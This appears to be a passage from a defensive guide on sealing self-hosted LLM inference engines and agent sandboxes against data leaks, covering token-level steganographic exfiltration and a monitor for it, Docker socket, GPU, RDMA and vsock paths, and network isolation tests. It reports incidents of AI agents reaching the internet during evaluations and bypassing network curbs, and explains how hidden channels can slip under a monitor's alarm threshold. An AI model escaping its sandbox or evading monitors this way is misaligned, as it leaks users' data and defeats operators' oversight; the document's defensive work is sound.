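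Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, looked for attackers who stay just inside that variation. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatched token, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack. Their monitor gives weight to mismatches where the two leading tokens weren't close, and adds up the evidence over many answers. If later traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

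In the first test, the attacker's program didn't know the seed, and the monitor detected it in all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. In the second test, the attacker knew the seed and could hide much better. The monitor caught the attacker on Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it raised no alarm within 250 answers even at 0.0304 bits per token. The second test is more relevant because an engine needs the seed to choose tokens normally, so an attacker with full control of the engine would presumably have it.

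The next table applies these rates to Synacktiv's speed and model size. The two lower rates come from other models, so the times are rough.

| How the engine hides data | Bits per token | 3,000-byte prompt | 59 GiB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token, readable or not | 17.6 | 6 seconds | 4.2 years |
| Plausible tokens, without knowing the seed | 0.18 | 10 minutes | 400 years |
| Near-ties only, knowing the seed | 0.03 | 1 hour | 2,400 years |

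Judging by the published error rates, answers in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test averaged about 280 tokens. Across 250 of them, an attacker could have sent around 265 bytes without triggering an alarm, enough for several passwords. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method may slow the theft of weights but doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets. They also assume that the engine has no other channel, such as the timing of its answers.

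The check requires a second GPU server and a log of every prompt, which must also be protected. That may be worthwhile for a company that has trained a valuable model, but Synacktiv's weights are public, so the check would mostly protect something that isn't secret.

### Shared directories

Data can leave through a writable directory that the engine shares with the host if another program sends the directory's contents elsewhere. Backup software may copy the files to a cloud service, and a virus scanner may upload a suspicious file to its maker. A second container that mounts the same directory and has internet access can send everything in it. Removing the engine's network interface doesn't block this traffic, because other programs send it.

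The operator can mount the weights read-only, as Synacktiv does, and add `--read-only` to the container's start command so that the engine can't write to its own file system either. Programs that need scratch space can use a temporary directory in memory, for example with `--tmpfs /tmp:size=1g`. With this setup, vLLM loses its compiled files at each restart, so it starts more slowly.

The directory for a Unix socket has to stay writable, but it should contain only the socket, and backups should skip it. Host programs running as root shouldn't open files there, because the engine could leave a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to a host file that only root can read.

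### Logs and metrics

Docker and Podman normally record whatever a container prints, and many companies forward those records to a central log service, often off-site. An engine with no network interface can therefore send text to the internet by printing it. This can happen even if the engine isn't compromised, because some engines print prompts when an operator turns on detailed logging.

Metrics can also carry data out, but more slowly. A monitoring program typically reads numbers such as queue length and memory use from the engine every 15 seconds. If it reads 100 numbers of eight bytes each, a compromised engine can send up to 53 bytes a second, enough to leak a 3,000-byte prompt in about a minute. Metrics can also include text labels, which hold much more data.

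Keeping the engine's log on the server, with a size limit, closes the first path. The proxy can supply most of what a central service needs, including the time, status and length of each request, because all the traffic passes through it and the engine can't change its records. But anyone investigating a fault has to log in to the server. Crash reports need the same treatment, because they contain a copy of the engine's memory, including the prompts, and a program on the host usually collects them.

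Reading logs in a browser can also send data out. In an example from PromptArmor, an application blocks an answer that contains a harmful image address. If a developer later opens the same answer in a log viewer that displays images, the browser still requests the image, so the viewer needs its own content security policy.

### The Docker control socket

The Docker command starts containers by sending requests to the Docker daemon through a Unix socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`. The daemon normally runs as root. For some monitoring tools and reverse proxies, the operator is expected to mount this socket in the tool's container so that the tool can see which other containers are running.

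A process that can use the Docker socket can have the daemon start a new container with access to the host's network and entire file system. As root in that container, it can read every prompt, change the firewall and connect the engine to the internet. This works even from a container started with `--network none`, if the socket is mounted inside it.

Mounting the socket with `:ro` protects the file from deletion or replacement, but a program can still connect to it and send any request.

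The engine, the reverse proxy and the tool sandbox do not need the socket, so removing their access to it does not affect them. If a monitoring tool needs it, the operator can run the tool directly on the host, or put a filter in front of the socket that permits only a few read requests. Even read requests can reveal secrets, because a container's description includes its environment variables. In rootless mode, the daemon has only the rights of the account that runs it, but these still include control of every container under that account.

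### GPU device files

A program uses an NVIDIA GPU through device files, which look like ordinary files but pass requests to the driver in the kernel. Senges found that every account on the server could open these files by default, and so could send requests to the driver. That access alone doesn't let an account read all of the GPU's memory, but a single flaw in the driver could expose all of it.

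Each GPU has its own file, such as `/dev/nvidia0`, and all the GPUs share two more. `/dev/nvidiactl` lists the GPUs and sets up access to them, but a program still needs permission to open a particular GPU's file. `/dev/nvidia-uvm` manages memory across every GPU, so Senges considers it the more dangerous. An attacker who controls one team's engine and knows a flaw in the part of the driver behind this file could perhaps read another team's prompts. If the other team's engine has a network connection, the data could also leave through it.

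Synacktiv gave each engine's account access only to its own GPU's device file and the shared control file. The driver has a setting for these permissions, but it doesn't apply to `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, so Senges wrote a small systemd service that corrects that file's permissions after it appears.

Removing `/dev/nvidia-uvm` altogether is safer, but CUDA, NVIDIA's own computing system, won't start without it. llama.cpp can use Vulkan instead, and Senges compared the two on the same card:

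| Test | CUDA, tokens a second | Vulkan, tokens a second | CUDA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 2,048-token prompt | 8,704.94 | 7,976.25 | 9.14% |
| Reading a 131,072-token prompt | 5,514.09 | 5,404.22 | 2.03% |
| Generating an answer | 217.70 | 217.36 | 0.16% |

For the 2,048-token prompt, the difference is about two hundredths of a second, which is a very small slowdown for removing a device that every engine on the machine would otherwise share. These figures are for one model on one card. Engines that depend on CUDA, such as vLLM on NVIDIA hardware, can't run without the device, but they can avoid sharing it if each runs alone on its machine.

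### RDMA adapters and virtual-machine sockets

RDMA, which some engines use as a fast link between machines, can bypass a network namespace unless the operator configures it. Linux makes an RDMA device available to every network namespace in shared mode, but to only one in exclusive mode (Pandit, 2017, *rdma-system(8)*).

An engine in a namespace without a normal network interface may therefore still have a fast connection to other machines if it can open the adapter's device files. A container gets those files only if the operator passes them in. An engine that runs directly on the host, for example under systemd with `PrivateNetwork=yes`, may get them even if nobody chose to expose them.

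`rdma system show` displays the mode, and `rdma system set netns exclusive` changes it to exclusive. Linux refuses the change if other network namespaces already exist, so the second command has to run at start-up, before Docker creates any. An engine on a single machine doesn't need RDMA, so the operator can leave the adapter's driver unloaded. Synacktiv also blocked `nvidia_peermem`, a kernel module that lets some network adapters read GPU memory directly. An engine that runs across several machines may need both RDMA and `nvidia_peermem`, and then the switch has to filter the traffic.

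The other connection is the virtual-machine socket, or vsock, which links a virtual machine to its host without an IP network. Before Linux 7.0, these sockets ignored network namespaces (Garzarella, 2026, *AF_VSOCK*), so a program in one namespace could connect to a virtual machine started in another.

Linux 7.0 added a separate mode, called local, in which a socket can reach only others in its own namespace. The default is still the old behaviour, so upgrading the kernel isolates nothing by itself. A new namespace takes its mode from a setting in the namespace that creates it. Garzarella's example sets this in a temporary namespace, which for the engine would look like this:

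```
unshare --net sh -c \
  'sysctl -w net.vsock.child_ns_mode=local && ip netns add engine'
```

The temporary namespace is necessary because Linux locks the setting after the first value is written. Afterwards, `/proc/sys/net/vsock/ns_mode` inside `engine` should read `local`, and nobody can change it.

The new mode fully supports connections from a host to its virtual machines and connections within one machine. It doesn't add namespaces to the drivers that a virtual machine uses to reach its host, according to the developers' summary in LWN's *vsock* (2026). Those drivers stay in the old mode, and a program in a local namespace can't use them. This helps an operator whose container host is itself a virtual machine, because a local namespace cuts the engine off from the machine underneath.

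On an older kernel, the operator can leave the vsock modules unloaded if nothing needs them, or block vsock sockets with systemd's `RestrictAddressFamilies=`, within the limits of that setting. Some container programs also block these sockets with a system call filter.

### The shared kernel

An attacker who controls one container and knows a suitable flaw in the shared kernel can bypass namespaces, file permissions and device rules at once. The GPU driver adds to the risk because it is a large body of kernel code, and the engine must be able to call it.

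An operator can reduce the amount of kernel code an attacker can reach. Installing updates promptly is the most important step, though each new kernel requires a server restart. Synacktiv also uses AppArmor, a part of Linux that limits a program to listed files and capabilities and logs what it blocks. Writing 1 to `/proc/sys/kernel/modules_disabled` prevents anyone, including root, from loading more kernel modules until the next restart. When Senges tried this, CUDA failed to start because it was silently trying to load a module, so the operator has to load every module the engine needs before changing the setting.

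A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in one of the virtual devices it provides. If the host hands a whole GPU to the virtual machine, the engine no longer shares device files with other teams. Besides having the drawbacks that led Synacktiv to decide against it, a virtual machine can't use a Unix socket file to reach a proxy on the host. It needs a virtual network card or a vsock connection instead, which the operator also has to restrict.

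A virtual machine is easier to justify for the tool sandbox than for the engine. The sandbox runs whatever commands the agent writes, which gives an attacker many more ways to probe the kernel than a server that only answers requests does. The sandbox also rarely needs a GPU, so most of the cost and difficulty that Senges describes doesn't apply.

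## How can an operator check that the isolation holds?

An operator can check the isolation by trying to connect out from inside it while watching from the host for outgoing traffic. Reading the configuration isn't enough. In 2026, the testing company Irregular ran cybersecurity evaluations whose instructions stated that there was no internet access, but according to OpenAI (2026), a misconfiguration gave them access. Irregular has since added safeguards to the environment.

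Finding such a fault afterwards takes far more work than testing for it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the environment connected. Anthropic discovered this when it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had accessed Hugging Face's infrastructure. In a later search, Anthropic scanned transcripts for public IP addresses and web addresses, then used its model Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A connection test before the first run takes about a minute and would probably have exposed the fault.

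### Tests from inside

The tests have to use the engine's own network namespace. Many engine images have no network tools, so the operator can start a short-lived container that shares the engine's interfaces:

```
docker run --rm -it --pull never --cap-drop ALL \
    --network container:ENGINE_CONTAINER TOOLS_IMAGE sh
```

`TOOLS_IMAGE` stands for any staged image that contains `curl`, `nc` (which tries to connect to a port) and `dig` (which looks up names). The new container also uses the engine's resolver settings. Running the host's tools in the namespace with `nsenter` is less reliable for name lookups, because the tools may read the host's resolver settings. A lookup sent to 127.0.0.53 would then fail even if the engine's lookups get out.

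The table gives the expected results for the Compose example with isolated gateway mode. The first two addresses stand for a server on the internet that the operator controls, and 172.22.0.2 is a container on another Docker network.

| Target | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside IPv4 address | `nc -zv -w 5 203.0.113.7 443` | "Network is unreachable", at once |
| Outside IPv6 address | `nc -zv -w 5 2001:db8::7 443` | An error, at once |
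| Outside name | `dig +tries=1 engine-1430.probe.example.com` | No address |
| Host gateway address | `nc -zv -w 5 172.20.0.1 22` | "No route to host" after a few seconds |
| Container on another network | `nc -zv -w 5 172.22.0.2 80` | "Network is unreachable" |
| Proxy on the same network | `nc -zv -w 5 172.20.0.3 80` | Connects |
| Cloud metadata address | `nc -zv -w 5 169.254.169.254 80` | "Network is unreachable" |
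| Permitted path | A prompt sent to 127.0.0.1:8080 on the host | An answer from the model |

A tool sandbox's permitted path would be a download from the package mirror. The inference engine never needs to open a connection, so its permitted path starts at the client. If the engine is behind a Unix socket, the path would be a prompt sent through nginx to the socket.

The name test needs a domain the operator owns, with a wildcard record that gives every name under `probe.example.com` an address. The first part of the name should be new for each test, because a resolver can answer a repeated name from its cache.

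The metadata address needs its own row because it isn't a public internet address, so a firewall that blocks only public addresses may allow connections to it. The test uses `nc`, which only opens and closes a connection, because fetching a page from the metadata service could put the machine's credentials in the test log.

Port 22 is only an example for the gateway row, and a failed connection there doesn't show whether port 5432 is reachable. The command `ss -ltn` on the host lists the ports on which its programs accept TCP connections, and the operator should try each one that is open on all addresses.

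These tests use direct connections, so they would miss a relay. To check the proxy, the operator can run `curl -x http://172.20.0.3:80 http://203.0.113.7/`, which requests an outside page through nginx and should return error 403. From a sandbox with a fixed package mirror, the operator can request a real public package that the mirror's snapshot doesn't contain. If the package arrives, the mirror can reach the internet.

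### Why some of the tests must succeed

A connection can fail for reasons unrelated to isolation, such as a mistyped address or a lost network interface on the engine's container, and the failure looks like a successful block. The permitted path therefore has to work in the same session. Otherwise an unusable engine would pass the test, and someone would probably loosen the firewall in a hurry to get it working again.

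The operator should also run each test first in an ordinary container on a connected machine, using that machine's gateway and neighbours, and confirm that it succeeds. A test that fails on both machines is no evidence of isolation. Tests against outside IPv6 addresses often fail on both because many offices have no IPv6 internet connection. If the internet provider later turns IPv6 on, an untested path may open. Until then, an IPv6 address on the office network is a better target.

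The kind of failure matters as well:

- **"Network is unreachable"** normally means that the kernel found no route and sent nothing.
- **A timeout** means that no reply came. A firewall may have dropped the packet, or the packet may have left the building and only the reply got lost, as can happen when the host forwards packets without masquerading.
- **"Connection refused"** usually means that the target answered and has no program on that port, so the engine can reach it. Some firewall rules produce the same message, but the operator should treat it as a failed test until they have found the rule.

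`nc` can't tell whether a UDP packet arrived, so the operator has to check that from outside the container.

### Testing two blocks separately

A smaller operator can copy OpenAI's two independent layers of network isolation by combining the container's isolation with a rule on the company's router. Two rules in the same host firewall aren't independent, because one reload can remove both.

If two blocks are in place, a test against an internet address passes when either one works. At Synacktiv, the server itself has no internet access, so tests against internet addresses would still pass if someone had replaced `--network=none` with an ordinary network.

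The operator can test the container's isolation alone by trying to reach another machine on the office network from it, since the router's internet rule doesn't affect that traffic. They can test the router's rule alone by trying the outside addresses from an ordinary container on the same server. Both attempts should fail.

### Watching from the host

A test from inside covers one connection at one moment. A packet counter in the host's firewall covers every program in the container for as long as the rule exists. The first command below adds a rule that repeats a block Docker already applies to the internal network, and the second shows how many packets the rule has dropped:

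```
iptables -I DOCKER-USER -i br-llm-in ! -o br-llm-in -j DROP
iptables -w -L DOCKER-USER -v -n -x
```

The count should stay at zero, because the engine has no default route and ordinary connection attempts fail before they reach the host. A higher number suggests that a process has added a route or written packets directly to the interface. The counter doesn't include packets that leave through a second network.

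A capture on the host's outer interface, here `eth0`, can show that a packet got out even though no reply came back:

```
tcpdump -ni eth0 host 203.0.113.7 or host 2001:db8::7 \
    or net 172.20.0.0/16 or port 53
```

The command matches the test server's addresses because masquerading replaces the engine's address. The third condition matches packets that left without masquerading, and the fourth matches ordinary name lookups. Outgoing packets reach tcpdump after passing the host's firewall, so any packet from the engine in this capture is a leak. If the host has a VPN, its tunnel needs a separate capture, because the traffic is already encrypted when it reaches `eth0`. Restarting the engine during the capture can reveal connections that nobody thought to test. The operator can drop the filter for this if the host has little other traffic.

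The resolver's log shows lookups that another program made for the engine, even if the answer never reached the container. On a host with systemd-resolved, `resolvectl monitor` prints lookups as they happen. If the log lists only the host as the source, a lookup from inside the container can still be identified by a test name such as `engine-1430`. If that name appears in the log of the domain's own DNS server, the query has reached the internet.

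The tests so far don't show who can get in. Docker warns that if an operator turns off its firewall management and adds no replacement rules, containers lose masquerading and machines on the local network can reach all their ports. Those tests would pass on such a host, even though the whole office could reach the engine. From another office machine, the operator should try ports 8080 and 8000 on the server, then add a route to the container networks through the server and try the containers' own addresses. In the Compose example, all of these attempts should fail.

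### Why a passed test goes stale

Docker writes its firewall rules when it creates a network, and another program can remove them later. On systems with firewalld, reloading the firewall deletes Docker's rules, and Docker has to create them again. Two advisories from July 2025 describe Docker versions that restored only some of these rules: GitHub's *Moby firewalld reload removes bridge network isolation* (2025) and GitHub's *Moby firewalld reload makes published container ports accessible from remote hosts* (2025).

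| | CVE-2025-54410 | CVE-2025-54388 |
|---|---|---|
| What opens after a reload | Every port between containers on different ordinary bridge networks | Published ports, even those published only on 127.0.0.1, to machines with a route to the bridge network |
| Affected versions | Up to 25.0.12, and from 26.0.0-rc1 to before 28.0.0 | From 28.2.0 to before 28.3.3 |
| Fixed versions | 25.0.13 and 28.0.0 | 28.3.3 |
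| Severity | Low, 3.3 out of 10 | Medium, 4.6 out of 10 |

An operator who upgraded from version 27 to 28.2 would have removed one flaw but introduced the other. NIST's *CVE-2025-54410 Detail* describes the fix in 25.0.13 as not yet released, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-54410* (2025), updated in March 2026, lists it as released.

Containers that are only on internal networks stay isolated in both cases, so the engine in the Compose example would be safe. The proxy would not, because it is also on an ordinary network. With the first flaw, a compromised proxy could reach every port of containers on other ordinary networks. With the second, anyone on the office network could add a route through the server and use nginx without an SSH account. Every test from the engine would still pass, so the operator should repeat them from the proxy and from another machine.

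Operators who can't upgrade can restart Docker after each firewalld reload, recreate the bridge networks, or use rootless mode, which neither flaw affects. A fixed version restores Docker's own rules, but probably not the ones an operator added to `DOCKER-USER` by hand. Those rules need to be in the firewall's permanent configuration, or a service needs to add them again.

A reboot removes everything the operator set only by running a command, including network namespaces, `sysctl -w` settings and `iptables` rules. An engine won't start if its namespace is missing, which is safe, but a missing firewall rule causes no error. A reboot can also change whether Docker or another program, such as a VPN, turns on packet forwarding first. When Docker turns it on, it also sets the firewall to drop forwarded packets that no rule accepts. If forwarding is already on when Docker starts, Docker doesn't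 set this drop policy, and a manually created namespace that relied on it could gain a path outward.

Upgrades can change the rules too. Docker can now use nftables instead of iptables, but it doesn't create the default drop policy when it does. A kernel upgrade can add a new way to forward packets, such as the `force_forwarding` setting.

Someone may also connect the engine to a second network. The command `docker events --filter type=network --filter event=connect` prints a line each time this happens, so a monitoring program can raise an alert.

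OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, or from a change made by someone who didn't know it affected security.

### When to repeat the tests

The operator should run the full set of tests, including the captures and the tests from other machines, after every upgrade of Docker, the kernel or the engine, and after any change to the firewall or the networks. Before the system first goes into service, the operator should also reload the firewall, restart Docker and reboot the server, and run the tests after each step.

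An agent's sandbox needs a shorter check before every run, because the environment may have changed since the last one. The program that launches the agent can run this script and refuse to continue if it fails:

```
#!/bin/sh
getent hosts mirror.llm.internal || exit 1
nc -z -w 5 mirror.llm.internal 443 || exit 1
getent hosts "$(date +%s).probe.example.com" && exit 1
for target in "203.0.113.7 443" "2001:db8::7 443" \
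    "172.20.0.1 22" "172.22.0.2 80" "169.254.169.254 80"
do
    nc -z -w 5 $target && exit 1
done
exit 0
```

The first two checks pass only if the package mirror works, which also proves that both tools are present. The script fails if any lookup or connection in the remaining checks succeeds. The script should run in a fresh container that shares the sandbox's network, so that files left by an earlier agent can't affect the result. It counts "Connection refused" as a block, so it doesn't replace the full tests.

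An engine may run for months without a restart, so the operator can set a timer to run a similar script every hour. If the script finds an open path, the operator knows that it opened within the last hour and has a much shorter period of activity to investigate.

A fixed script checks only the paths that somebody thought of. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, and is developing tools that use its own models to look for gaps. A small company probably can't test continuously, but it can have an employee who didn't build the system spend a day trying to break out of it.

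### From an alert to a stop

Monitoring helps only on the workloads it covers, and an operator can easily check for gaps by running the name test from every container that `docker ps` lists and confirming that each attempt appears in the log and raises an alert. OpenAI found such a gap after the July incident. It had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work instead of research workloads like those in the incident, and it is now extending the monitoring to every workload that gives a model tools. With hindsight, the company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

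An alert also has to trigger an automatic stop. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that an OpenAI training run in September 2026 failed to stop automatically, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In two and a half hours, an inference engine could leak 450 prompts of 3,000 bytes each at one name lookup a second, or a 100 MB adapter at 100 lookups a second.

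OpenAI's plan after the July incident was for its teams to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default, though half an hour is still long enough to lose many prompts. On an isolated engine, where the counter should always be zero, a program can act without waiting for a person:

```
while sleep 5; do
    n=$(iptables -w -L DOCKER-USER -v -n -x |
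        awk '/br-llm-in/ {print $1}')
    [ "$n" = 0 ] || { docker pause ENGINE_CONTAINER; break; }
done
```

This reads the counter every five seconds and freezes the container if the number isn't zero. It also freezes the container if the rule has disappeared, for example after a firewall reload, because the result is then empty. `docker pause` keeps the engine's memory intact for an investigation. Users lose the service until someone has looked into the alarm, even if it is false, but false alarms should be rare on a network that should carry no outside traffic.

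Even a stop within five seconds can come too late to protect a single prompt. The counter is still useful because it records packets the firewall has blocked, so the program can freeze the engine before an attacker finds an open path. Other containers on the faulty network should stop too. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that some of them might have reached the internet.

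The automatic stop needs its own test. The simplest is to delete the counting rule, check that the container freezes within a few seconds, then restore the rule, unpause the container and start the script again.
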